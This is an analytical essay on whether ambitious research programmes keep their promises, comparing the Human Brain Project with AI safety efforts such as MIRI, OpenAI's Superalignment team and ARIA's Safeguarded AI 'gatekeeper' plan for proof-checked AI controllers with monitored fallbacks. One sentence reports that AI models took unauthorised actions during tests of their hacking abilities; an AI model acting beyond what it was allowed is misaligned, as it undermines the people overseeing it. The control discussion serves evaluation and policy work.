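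Open Philanthropy decided against giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1.5 million a year and gave it $500,000. A year later it gave $3.75 million over three years, even though most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it explained the increase by citing an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. It added about $2.65 million in 2019, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

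### "Largely failed"

By then MIRI had a second, more ambitious programme, begun in 2017, to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand and align than today's neural networks. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that some of the researchers hoped it might eventually lead to solutions for all the basic alignment problems, and that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

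He measured progress by what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For instance, mathematicians were once deeply confused about infinity, but after Georg Cantor's work in the nineteenth century even students could reason about it clearly. This is real progress, but it is hard to detect for anyone except the people who feel less confused.

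MIRI made its work even harder to judge by keeping most of its results private. Soares feared that a good theory of alignment might also help people build dangerous AI, and he said researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about publication. He acknowledged that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.

Donors funded MIRI regardless. Before its December 2017 fundraiser ended, MIRI had raised about $3.16 million that year, more than its $3 million goal (MIRI 2017). The fundraiser later passed its highest target too. MIRI's spending grew from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020.

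In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because they haven't seen most of the research.

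This statement concerned only the programme that began in 2017, though people sometimes take it as a verdict on the mathematical agenda of 2014, which MIRI kept working on. But MIRI (2024) later wrote that researchers had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that the whole field was very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI made policy and public communication its main work, and now argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Its leaders said they made the change because they had less hope than before in a technical solution, and because politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than the leaders expected. One person at MIRI disagreed in the same document, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best.

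The group working on the mathematical agenda left to continue independently, as MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter. MIRI (2025) says it still supports a small amount of technical alignment research, but its best-known recent work is a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares warning against superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes the organization's work since the change as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and "the need for a global halt".

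### Failed ideas and broken promises

| | Could anyone test the claim? | Did the resources arrive? | Who reported the shortfall? | What survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Partly: it had a deadline and a rough test, but no milestones | No, according to Kahn | Leike and anonymous insiders | The weak-to-strong experiment; automated research at Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 2027 target | Partly: it has a date, but no definition of success | Apparently, though the budget is private | Nobody yet; DeepMind's team reported problems with one method | Probes, feature maps and internal checks on new models |
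| MIRI's 2017 programme | Hardly: most results were private | Yes | MIRI | Little that outsiders can use |

The Superalignment team and MIRI's 2017 programme both ended without a solution, but their failures support different conclusions. A hypothetical example shows how much the conclusion depends on funding. Suppose a funder thinks an idea has a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, a fully funded team has a 60% chance of producing convincing evidence within a few years, and a badly underfunded team has a 10% chance. If the idea is wrong, neither team will produce such evidence.

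When the fully funded team finds nothing, the chance that the idea is right falls to

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

When the underfunded team finds nothing, it falls only to

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%.

The first failure halves the funder's confidence, and the second barely changes it. So the end of the Superalignment team is strong evidence about OpenAI's pledge but weak evidence about whether automated alignment research can work. Anthropic's progress suggests that at least part of the idea was sound. MIRI had the money and several years, so its lack of results is better evidence against its approach, though Soares couldn't rule out that a different team would have done better.

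People also learned about the problems in different ways. MIRI and the DeepMind team announced their own disappointments. OpenAI's shortfall became public because some people left and others spoke anonymously. Kahn reports that some feared losing their jobs or shares, since OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Altman said he had not known that the agreements let the company take back shares, and promised to change them. Researchers can more easily admit that an idea disappointed them than a company can admit that it didn't fund one. A funder relying on public announcements would therefore hear about failed ideas sooner than about broken promises.

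Whether work survived depended heavily on whether it was published. OpenAI's team lasted less than a year, but it published its method and code, and Anthropic's agents were competing on the same measure in 2026. Other mathematicians can still build on logical induction, which was also published. MIRI's private programme lasted longer and cost far more than the 2014 agenda had in its early years, but researchers elsewhere can't even learn from its mistakes.

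## How far does the comparison with AI safety hold?

The case for applying the brain projects' lessons to AI safety research rests on three premises:

1. Brain megaprojects disappointed partly because nobody could test their goals, a few people controlled them, and funders rewarded exaggeration.
2. AI safety agendas have the same faults.
3. Safeguards that would have helped the brain projects would therefore help AI safety research too.

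All three are partly true, and the exceptions affect which safeguards are worth having.

### What the faults explain

The Human Brain Project would have failed to simulate a human brain even with clear tests and a fair competition, because nobody knew how to do it. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 but still didn't produce the simulation.

The faults helped an unreachable goal win the contest and then shielded it from critics, which is why the failure took so long and cost so much. Better safeguards would probably have moved money sooner to the atlas and the shared tools, which turned out well. AI safety funders should expect a similar benefit from safeguards, which can't rescue a mistaken idea but can help funders discover the mistake before they have spent as much on it.

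### Which faults AI safety shares

Ambitious AI safety projects most resemble the neuroscience megaprojects in setting goals that can't be tested. OpenAI's four-year plan and Anthropic's 2027 target both had dates but no agreed measure of success, and MIRI kept most of its later results private. But many smaller projects have clear tests, such as finding a goal that another team has hidden in a model.

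The comparison holds less well for control. No scientist directs AI safety research as Markram directed the Human Brain Project, and DeepMind's researchers didn't need Anthropic's permission to publish negative results about a method Anthropic used. But one foundation provides more than half of the philanthropic money, and a company has complete control over its own safety team. A more representative board helped the Human Brain Project, but it would do little about either problem in AI safety, where independent funding for critics would do more.

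The comparison is weakest on exaggeration. OpenAI admitted that its plan might fail, and MIRI's 2014 agenda promised little. No AI safety programme has had to win a public contest for a billion euros, and most are far smaller than the Human Brain Project, so each failure wastes less money. Companies may have a different reason to sound confident, since a convincing safety plan can reassure customers and regulators. Private funders also don't have to explain their failures to the public, so outsiders may never see anything like the 2015 mediators' report.

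### Someone else's deadline

If neuroscientists can't simulate a brain by 2023, they can try again in 2043. Patients may suffer from the delay, but a late success would still be valuable. AI safety researchers face a deadline that other people set, because their work may be useless if they finish it after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

Nobody knows when the deadline will arrive, but a simple model illustrates the effect of delay. Suppose the deadline has a 1% chance of arriving each month, and so a roughly even chance of arriving within six years. A delay of *m* months then multiplies a project's chance of finishing in time by 0.99 to the power *m*.

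| Delay | Reduction in the chance of finishing in time | Improvement needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Three months | 3% | 3% |
| One year | 11% | 13% |

Even if the monthly chance were 3%, a two-week review would reduce a project's expected value by only about 1.5%. An outside critic could easily improve a $10 million proposal by more than that in two weeks. So the deadline is a much better argument against year-long reviews than against quick checks, and writing down what would count as failure takes almost no time. The deadline is also an argument against any project that needs decades to produce results.

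### A subject that keeps changing

Rat cortex will work the same way in 2035 as it did in 2015, so old measurements keep their value. But an AI safety team may spend a year studying a model that its developer then replaces with one that works differently. A milestone tied to one model can become irrelevant before the team reaches it.

On the other hand, AI models are much easier to study than brains. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, describes interpretability as in a sense "an ideal neuroscience", because researchers can measure and edit every artificial neuron and connection. They can also copy a model and repeat an experiment exactly, and AI agents can now run some of these experiments in days.

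AI safety researchers therefore have less excuse than neuroscientists for making funders wait ten years to learn whether a project worked. But quick experiments can test only existing models, so a claim about systems much smarter than people is still as hard to check as Markram's claim about the human brain.

### When a broken promise is dangerous

The Human Brain Project's broken promises wasted money and goodwill. An exaggerated claim about AI safety could also persuade someone to release a dangerous system.

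Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous, and a company releases a model only if it thinks the risk is below 1%. Without a test, it releases nothing. A laboratory then offers a test that never flags a safe model and supposedly catches 95% of dangerous ones. When a model passes, the company puts the risk at

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

and releases it. If the test really catches only half of the dangerous models, the true risk is

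(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

The test is useful because it roughly halves the risk that a model is dangerous. Given an honest description of the test, the company would still have held the model back, but the exaggerated description leaves the public worse off than if there were no test.

A company racing its rivals might release the model regardless of the test result, in which case the false claim would do less damage. But the claim could still weaken the position of employees or officials who wanted to wait.

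The brain projects' closest equivalent to an AI safety test is the epilepsy software, since a surgeon who trusted it too much could remove the wrong tissue. Its developers are testing it in a randomised trial before hospitals rely on it. AI safety tests should have to meet a similar standard before anyone uses their results to justify releasing an AI system.

### Exaggerated dangers

Some critics think AI safety researchers exaggerate the dangers more than the solutions. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of imagined digital minds distracted people from harms AI companies were already causing. Alarm can also attract money to safety research and make a company's products seem more powerful. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It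 released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The critics are right about the incentives, but a claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Some have also made sacrifices to give their warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. OpenAI was suitably tentative in 2019, when it said it wasn't sure that withholding GPT-2 was the right decision. The evidence has also changed since then, because models have taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities.

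Exaggerated risks can still distort funding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group's estimate of the risk was about 170 times the sceptics', so a project that would remove 1% of the risk is worth about 170 times as much if the worried group is right. If applicants can choose the estimate, the applicant with the highest one will appear to offer the best value. A funder can prevent this by applying its own estimate to every proposal and asking applicants only what fraction of the risk they expect to remove.

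### The trouble with famous failures

People still discuss the Human Brain Project largely because it disappointed them. If eight out of ten famous failures and eight out of ten successes had untestable goals, having such goals would not predict failure, but nobody has counted how many projects in either group had them.

DeepMind is one counterexample. Its founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence", a goal as vague as emulating the brain's abilities, and ran the work inside a single company. Their programs later beat a world champion at Go and predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods had.

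DeepMind's ultimate goal was untestable, but its teams kept entering contests that other people scored. In the protein competition, the organisers used only proteins whose structures hadn't been published. One success picked with hindsight proves no more than one failure does, but this one suggests that a vague ambition does less harm when a project regularly faces tests it didn't design.

### Bold bets need honest odds

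A funder might answer that most ambitious projects should be expected to fail. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, the heiress who paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill. A success on that scale can make up for many failed grants.

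This is a strong argument for bold bets, but it works only if the funder knows roughly how likely they are to succeed. Suppose a funder can afford 20 of 100 equally expensive proposals. Of the 100, 20 have a 10% chance of a great success, and the other 80 have a 1% chance.

| What applicants say | Which projects win | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest odds | The 20 best | 2 | 88% |
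| Everyone claims 50% | A random 20 | 0.56 | 43% |

The figures are based on the assumptions that reviewers can't tell when claims are exaggerated and that the projects succeed or fail independently. If all twenty depended on the same idea about how AI models work, they might well all fail together.

The argument is also easy to misuse after a project fails, because anyone can then say that success was always unlikely. Markram came close to doing this when he later described his predictions as "vision statements". Funders can distinguish a reasonable bet that failed from an overpromise only if someone recorded the estimated chance of success beforehand.

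### Brain emulation as AI safety research

Some neuroscientists now ask AI safety funders to pay for brain research, so funders can apply the lessons of the brain megaprojects directly to these proposals. In 2018 the Human Brain Project's ethics researchers were studying how to manage the existential risks of AI because the project might contribute to building AI (Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, 2018, *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*). The new proposals instead treat brain simulation as a possible protection against those risks.

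The most ambitious idea is whole-brain emulation, a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal workings. Mineault and colleagues report the argument that such a model might have human-like values, or at least fail in ways people would recognise. Foresight Institute's *AI-first science*, a call for grant applications that closed on 31 October 2026, presents emulation as "a promising alternative to misaligned AI". The institute, a nonprofit that supports speculative technology, typically offers $30,000 to $100,000 per project. An earlier Foresight programme, the *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, awarded about $5 million a year and preferred cheaper, less detailed emulations.

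These sums are small compared with the cost of the goal. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates the cost of emulating whole brains, and Mineault and colleagues estimate the cost of mapping a human brain.

| Goal | Cost | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map a human brain with electron microscopes | $20–59 trillion | None given | Mineault and colleagues |
| Map a human brain with light microscopes | Possibly under $1 billion | Possibly within ten years | Mineault and colleagues |
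| Emulate a fly or a young fish | About $100 million | Three to eight years | Schons |
| Emulate a mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Schons |
| Emulate a human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Schons |

The cheap human map depends on labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, so that software can trace the neuron without people correcting its mistakes. Nobody has shown that this works on a whole brain. Schons suggests the first human map would cost about $100 billion, a hundred times the roadmap's hopeful figure. He also warns that emulating a human brain could easily cost ten times his estimate and take another 20 to 50 years.

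Some of the roadmap's other proposals are much more modest. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter by one of the roadmap's authors, describes an AI system that correctly identified a chihuahua in a photograph but labelled it a microwave once someone had added invisible noise. People don't make this mistake, and neuroscientists might learn why without emulating a human brain.

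For emulation itself, the deadline is a serious problem. If it has a 1% chance of arriving each month, the chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of 2048 is only about 7%. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, concludes that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AI that matches people generally, and would probably take about another year of physical work even with such AI to help. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but he is now less certain it would help, because AI is developing so fast.

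The link between emulation and safety is also unproven. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the safety benefits of simulated brains depend on assumptions that are "difficult to evaluate", and that a faithful copy of a human brain would include human flaws. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research would probably do more harm than good. One worry is that partial emulations would come first and speed up AI without making it safer. The 2026 memo estimates that a $100 million investment would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, so this objection seems weaker than the problem of timing.

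The field has already had a case of overpromising. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had "uploaded" one. In its *Announcement* (2026), the company presented human uploads as a way to flourish alongside superintelligence. Two days later, its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the virtual body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so it had little reason to belittle a real success.

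Researchers at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained another network to translate between them. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. One reviewer cited Blue Brain as a lesson and noted that the team had to argue against "an undefined target", because Eon hadn't published a paper or its code. The reviewer also asked whether a randomly wired network would have worked as well, which the team had suggested but not tested.

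Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Schons, who is at Eon according to Foresight's list of past grantees, expects a convincing mouse brain emulation in the 2030s. The people who know most about emulation often work together, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. An AI safety funder would therefore struggle to find expert reviewers with nothing to gain.

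Zanichelli and colleagues also say that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. The number of neurons is not an adequate measure. According to Schons, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as many as a human brain has, but had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse brain scan.

The report recommends emulating small animals convincingly before anyone invests heavily in mammals. This is good advice that would have benefited Blue Brain. A convincing test would compare the emulation with living animals in situations its builders hadn't seen, and with a randomly wired network attached to the same body.

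A fly or fish emulation costing about $100 million could be an excellent neuroscience project, but an AI safety funder should pay for it only if the expected safety benefit justifies the cost. Foresight makes that harder to judge because it scores even brain research partly on whether it would reduce existential risk from AI within short timelines. An applicant with a good idea for cheaper brain mapping therefore has a reason to promise safer AI as well.

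## How can a funder tell a justified change of plan from a weakened goal?

Researchers should change their plans when they learn something important, so a funder shouldn't treat every change as a broken promise. Suppose a laboratory wins money to develop a malaria vaccine in five years. If a rival brings out an excellent vaccine in the third year, the laboratory has a good reason to work on drug-resistant malaria instead. But if its own vaccine fails and it asks the funder to count its stored blood samples as success, it is attempting goal substitution, which means judging a project by an easier or different goal than the one originally promised, without saying so.

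A justified change of plan can still weaken the goal. A laboratory funded to develop a vaccine might announce in the second year that it cannot produce one and will build a blood bank for other researchers instead. That could be the best use of the remaining money, but there would still be no vaccine. A funder has to judge separately whether the change was sensible and what happened to the original goal. The Human Brain Project and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme both changed their goals, but kept very different records of the changes.

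### The Commission's ten-year assessment

Pipa and colleagues, five outside experts, finished a strongly positive assessment of the Human Brain Project for the European Commission in July 2024. They credit the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields and call its data and computing platform, EBRAINS, unprecedented. They report that the project exceeded 9 of its 15 key performance indicators (KPIs), the numbers that managers track as signs of progress. It did best on the indicators that counted how many institutions used EBRAINS or gave it data and models.

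The project set these indicators itself. Those that mention EBRAINS almost certainly don't date from 2013, because the teams only combined their separate platforms under that name near the end of the project. The indicators are a reasonable measure of how widely the platform spread, but a project could beat all of them without getting any closer to emulating a brain.

Even the figures on use are weaker than they look. In its summary, the panel counts 8,475 "returning users", but it warns in a later chapter that the figures don't separate out people who logged in only once. It also says that judging the platform's commercial potential would require the number of users outside the consortium, which is missing. The panel argues that even a lower figure would be good for such a young platform, which may be true but isn't what the summary claims.

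The panel's choice of goal mattered more than any of these numbers. Pipa and colleagues describe the project's "specific objective" as a shared computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists collect, analyse and model data. They later quote a further aim from the original proposal, which was to emulate the brain's abilities. In their summary and conclusions, they praise the infrastructure at length but don't assess whether the project achieved the emulation. They concede that understanding the brain is as formidable a challenge as it was in 2013.

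In two chapters the panel did return to the original proposal, and its judgement there was much harsher. It found the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented", with little direct effect on the applications the proposal had foreseen. In robotics, it said the consortium had failed to take a strategic view of the possible uses and had produced only a few examples by the end. But in its summary the panel described both fields as areas of significant progress and pioneering work, so an official who read only the summary would not learn of either criticism.

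The panel's best defence is that it judged the project against its contract, which specified infrastructure. The partners built the platforms the contract required, and the hope of emulating the brain had no deadline. Auditors are right to check work against the signed contract, even if the people doing the work once talked about something grander. Infrastructure was also a goal from the start, so nobody invented it in 2023 to hide a failure.

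This defence is enough to clear the panel of unfairly changing the criteria, but it doesn't justify leaving out an assessment of one goal. Emulating the brain's abilities was in the proposal that won the contest, and the Commission had asked the panel to judge the project against both its own objectives and the general aims of the Flagship scheme, which included tackling grand scientific challenges. One sentence saying that the project had not achieved this emulation would have been enough.

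### What Frégnac thought was missing

Yves Frégnac had described the underlying problem eight months before the panel finished. In his account, the project "renormalized" many of its objectives along the way, and the Commission often replaced the reviewers between phases. He concludes that reviewers had no single set of criteria to use from start to finish. He also thinks KPIs suit industrial projects better than basic research, where results can take years to publish. He recommends that the same experts follow a Flagship throughout.

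All five panel members had taken part in at least some of the earlier reviews, so they knew the project's history, but they were also assessing a project they had helped to monitor. The Commission department responsible for the Flagship chose them, and its officials assisted them. The interviewees they name all came from inside the consortium. The panel worked by consensus, so readers can't tell whether any member disagreed.

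None of this proves the panel was biased, and Frégnac isn't neutral either. He openly chose to focus on the project's disappointments because he thinks people learn more from failure.

Pipa and colleagues count the project's willingness to redefine its goals among its strengths. They acknowledge that some outsiders saw this as a lack of focus, but argue that it let the project respond quickly to new developments. The project's improvement after the mediators made it change course in 2015 supports their view. But outsiders may be unable to tell a project that adapts well from one that drifts towards whatever it can deliver.

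A simple calculation shows how much difference the choice of goal can make. Suppose a project could plausibly be said to have any of five goals, and has a 30% chance of reaching each one, independently of the others. If the funder fixes one goal at the start, the project succeeds 30% of the time. If its leaders can pick the goal at the end, the chance that they have something to pick is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

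The scientists are equally good in both cases. So a report of success means little unless the reader knows when somebody chose the goal.

### The plan for an AI gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund risky research. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, published the original plan in February 2024 and revised it later that year. He wanted a mathematical guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, because an AI model can pass every test and still misbehave in a situation nobody tried (Dalrymple, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024).

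His proposal was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within limits that people had agreed on. Balancing an electricity grid was one of his examples, and the method would work roughly like this:

1. **Describe the world.** AI systems help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies and how often equipment fails. People check the model.
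2. **Say what counts as safe.** The engineers write a specification, such as a limit on the chance that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. **Train a controller.** The developers adapt a powerful AI model into a smaller system that is easier to verify.
4. **Prove that it is safe.** Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. A simple, trusted program checks the proof.
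5. **Watch it work.** If the real grid stops behaving like the model, or a safety check fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds it, but engineers still have to trust the model of the grid and the specification.

ARIA likened the guarantees it wanted to those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple aimed to show by the end of the programme that a system with such guarantees could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field. Full use in that field had to be worth billions of pounds.

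He hoped this would persuade scientists, companies and governments that they could use powerful AI only inside such safeguards and still benefit from it. In his model, rivals would agree to this if the necessary research took less than 15 years and the safeguarded systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. He guessed that people expected 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These numbers make his reasoning unusually clear, but they are assumptions, and the plan didn't explain how anyone would measure the change in opinion.

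### Was the gatekeeper feasible?

Dalrymple acknowledged that most people considered such guarantees "either impossible or impracticable". He set out to refute three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system would not be competitive, and that nobody would use it.

The first objection is the most serious. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argued that a proof concerns a mathematical model, and that nobody has models of the physical world accurate enough to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will do in it. For example, a proof about the grid controller might assume that no more than two power lines fail at once, but a storm could bring down five. Collecting the data needed for accurate models would also be extremely hard.

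Dalrymple partly answered this by restricting the programme to problems that scientists already understood in principle and by planning to monitor whether the real system still matched its model. These measures make the plan reasonable for a grid, but less convincing for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a model of how those people will react. The 2024 plan went beyond the evidence when it called the gatekeeper a potentially "universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. The promised demonstration was narrower and easier to defend.

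### How ARIA changed the programme

The plan had three technical areas. One would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would adapt AI systems to use those tools, and the last would apply the results to real problems. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning work, and published the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in June of that year.

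ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published that November, Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the team was supposed to create. When he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

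ARIA then dropped a second part of the plan, a further round of funding for physical applications such as energy and supply chains. It cancelled the call and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director. ARIA said on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the "core mission" of building a mathematical toolkit "remains the same".

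In May 2026 the programme published a new thesis. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, so the £18 million would do more good if ARIA spent it on the tools. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers, so the programme would help society withstand attacks and accidents instead.

The first reason is good, and outsiders can check much of it. The call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a benchmark in which ordinary AI models received only a formal specification and had to write a program and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. The tasks were much easier than verifying a power grid, but the results support Dalrymple's view that a special team had become less valuable. He would have had the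 same reason to cancel it even if the rest of the programme had been going perfectly.

But faster AI progress should have made the demonstration on a power grid easier, so it doesn't explain why ARIA dropped the physical applications. ARIA says it dropped them because events had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The argument seems to be that a gatekeeper offers little protection if dangerous models are available without one. That is sensible, but the only evidence ARIA gives is the speed of AI progress. A model can be very capable without being openly available, so ARIA should have used the announcement to name the models or events that changed its mind.

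The second reason is harder to assess. The programme was supposed to help bring about international agreement on gatekeepers by showing that they worked. In May 2026 nobody had yet seen that demonstration, which may be partly why agreement looked unlikely. Ammann may well be right about the politics, but this reason is still partly an admission that the original route to safety was not working, whereas the first reason was good news from elsewhere.

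### What survived

| Original claim, 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Build a shared language and tools for models, specifications and proofs | Kept and expanded, with extra money |
| Fund a team to adapt powerful AI for this work | Dropped, because ARIA expects ordinary AI models to be good enough |
| Train a controller with proven safety limits that beats uncertified rivals in simulation | No longer a separate commitment |
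| Get an organisation to use a safeguarded system in a critical physical setting | Smaller projects continue, but ARIA cancelled the next round of funding |
| Build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers | Dropped in favour of making society more resilient |

The toolkit was always part of the plan, and Dalrymple wrote that the programme would be valuable if any one of its three areas succeeded, so it is fair to say that something important has survived. But calling the toolkit the "core mission" overstates its role, because the 2024 plan's stated goal was to show that a gatekeeper could work. The Commission's panel exaggerated the role of infrastructure in much the same way when it treated it as the Human Brain Project's specific objective.

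The new goal is also easier because most of the new guarantees will cover software that AI helps to write, whereas the original guarantee would have covered what an AI system does in the world. A verified firewall could block every forbidden connection and still let through an authorised AI agent that then does something harmful. ARIA argues in its call that software is a promising target because people can, in principle, describe everything it might do. That largely avoids Dickson's objection, but only because the programme has moved away from the problem he was writing about.

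Not every difference between the two documents weakens the goal. The 2024 summary promised an application worth billions of pounds, and the new thesis gives a value of hundreds of millions a year. The apparent tenfold cut comes from comparing the value over a system's whole life with the value for one year. A system worth £300 million a year would be worth £3 billion over ten years, before any adjustment for the delay. The detailed criteria in the 2024 plan already used the annual figure.

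ARIA deserves credit for making this comparison possible. It links to the original plan from the new one and states on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the machine-learning area "has been cancelled". The 2024 revision also listed its changes. One change weakened the plan by allowing some estimates that become correct only with unlimited computation, where the first version had called for firm limits. Few readers would have noticed this if Dalrymple hadn't pointed it out.

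The numbering is less helpful, because "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until ARIA cancelled that work, and now means applications. Ammann explains this in an appendix, but anyone who reads that ARIA has awarded £22 million in Technical Area 2 could easily conclude that the cancelled work had restarted.

ARIA had a good reason to cancel the machine-learning team and a plausible one to choose cybersecurity, but the new programme is a less ambitious attempt at the original problem. ARIA openly admits that it changed its plan but is vaguer about having lowered its ambition.

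### Can anyone test the new goals by the end of 2027?

The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its eight cybersecurity projects are testing whether AI can make mathematically verified software practical on a large scale. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code used on millions of Android phones.

Each project is easier to test than the gatekeeper was. Teams work in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent group attacks it for a week, and the team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. ARIA requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs so other experts can look for mistakes.

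A week of attacks is a useful but limited test. If attackers have a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw in that time, a seriously flawed system has a 60% chance of passing. The team may then move on to something else, so the attackers might never get a second try.

ARIA lists sensible criteria for judging the larger claim, that AI makes verification practical at scale, but sets no pass mark. The criteria include how realistic the assumed threats are and how likely people are to adopt the software. Ammann writes that the programme will keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is reasonable while AI is improving so fast, but it means the standard at the end of 2027 could be whatever the teams have achieved by then.

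The funding call contains the figures for a better test. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or

9,300 ÷ 27 ≈ 344 lines per person-year.

A team of four working for 15 months puts in five person-years, so at the seL4 team's rate it would verify about 1,700 lines. ARIA could say now that it expects at least ten times as many, or 17,000 lines of similarly difficult code. The comparison is imperfect because the seL4 team had to invent some of its methods and the new teams can spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. An independent expert would also have to decide what counts as similar. But a team that fell far short would struggle to claim that AI had transformed verification.

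The broadest aims can't be tested by 2027. The new thesis says the most important applications will be ones other people build after the programme ends. The funding call suggests that a robust solution to cyber defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, a figure based on what it calls a naive projection of the cost of cybercrime. An evaluator in 2027 should ignore both statements.

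### What happened when medicine tried this

Medical researchers have a lot of experience with this problem. They register a clinical trial's main outcome in advance, and reporting a different one without telling readers, known as outcome switching, is a form of goal substitution.

It matters because chance produces so many apparent successes. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one outcome. If researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is

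1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A notorious example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The drug did no better than a placebo on any of the eight outcomes in the original plan, but in 2001 the investigators reported that it was effective, based on other measures.

The sharp fall in positive results from large heart trials suggests that registration has helped, but it hasn't stopped researchers from switching their main outcomes. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues compared 147 properly registered trials with the published articles and found that the main outcome differed in 31% of them. Where they could tell what the change favoured, it was usually a statistically significant result.

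Ben Goldacre and colleagues then tried to correct the record as new trials were published. They checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a letter to the editor. The journals had publicly endorsed rules against such discrepancies, but they published only 23 of the letters.

A public register therefore achieves little unless somebody compares it with the final report and has the power to publish the differences. Medicine's rules also let researchers choose a new outcome to measure if they report and explain the change, which is most convincing when they make it before seeing which patients did better. The leaders of a research programme see their own progress every day, so they can't change a goal without knowing how the work is going, and their funder has to rely more on checking their reasons.

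### A procedure for funders

A funder could adapt these rules in four steps.

On the day it awards the money, the funder can publish a numbered list of the applicants' promises, copied from the winning proposal and the contract. If the two documents differ, the list includes both versions. Each promise keeps its number even if the project renames its parts. The list for the Human Brain Project would have included both the platforms and the emulation, and the assessors in 2024 would have had to address both.

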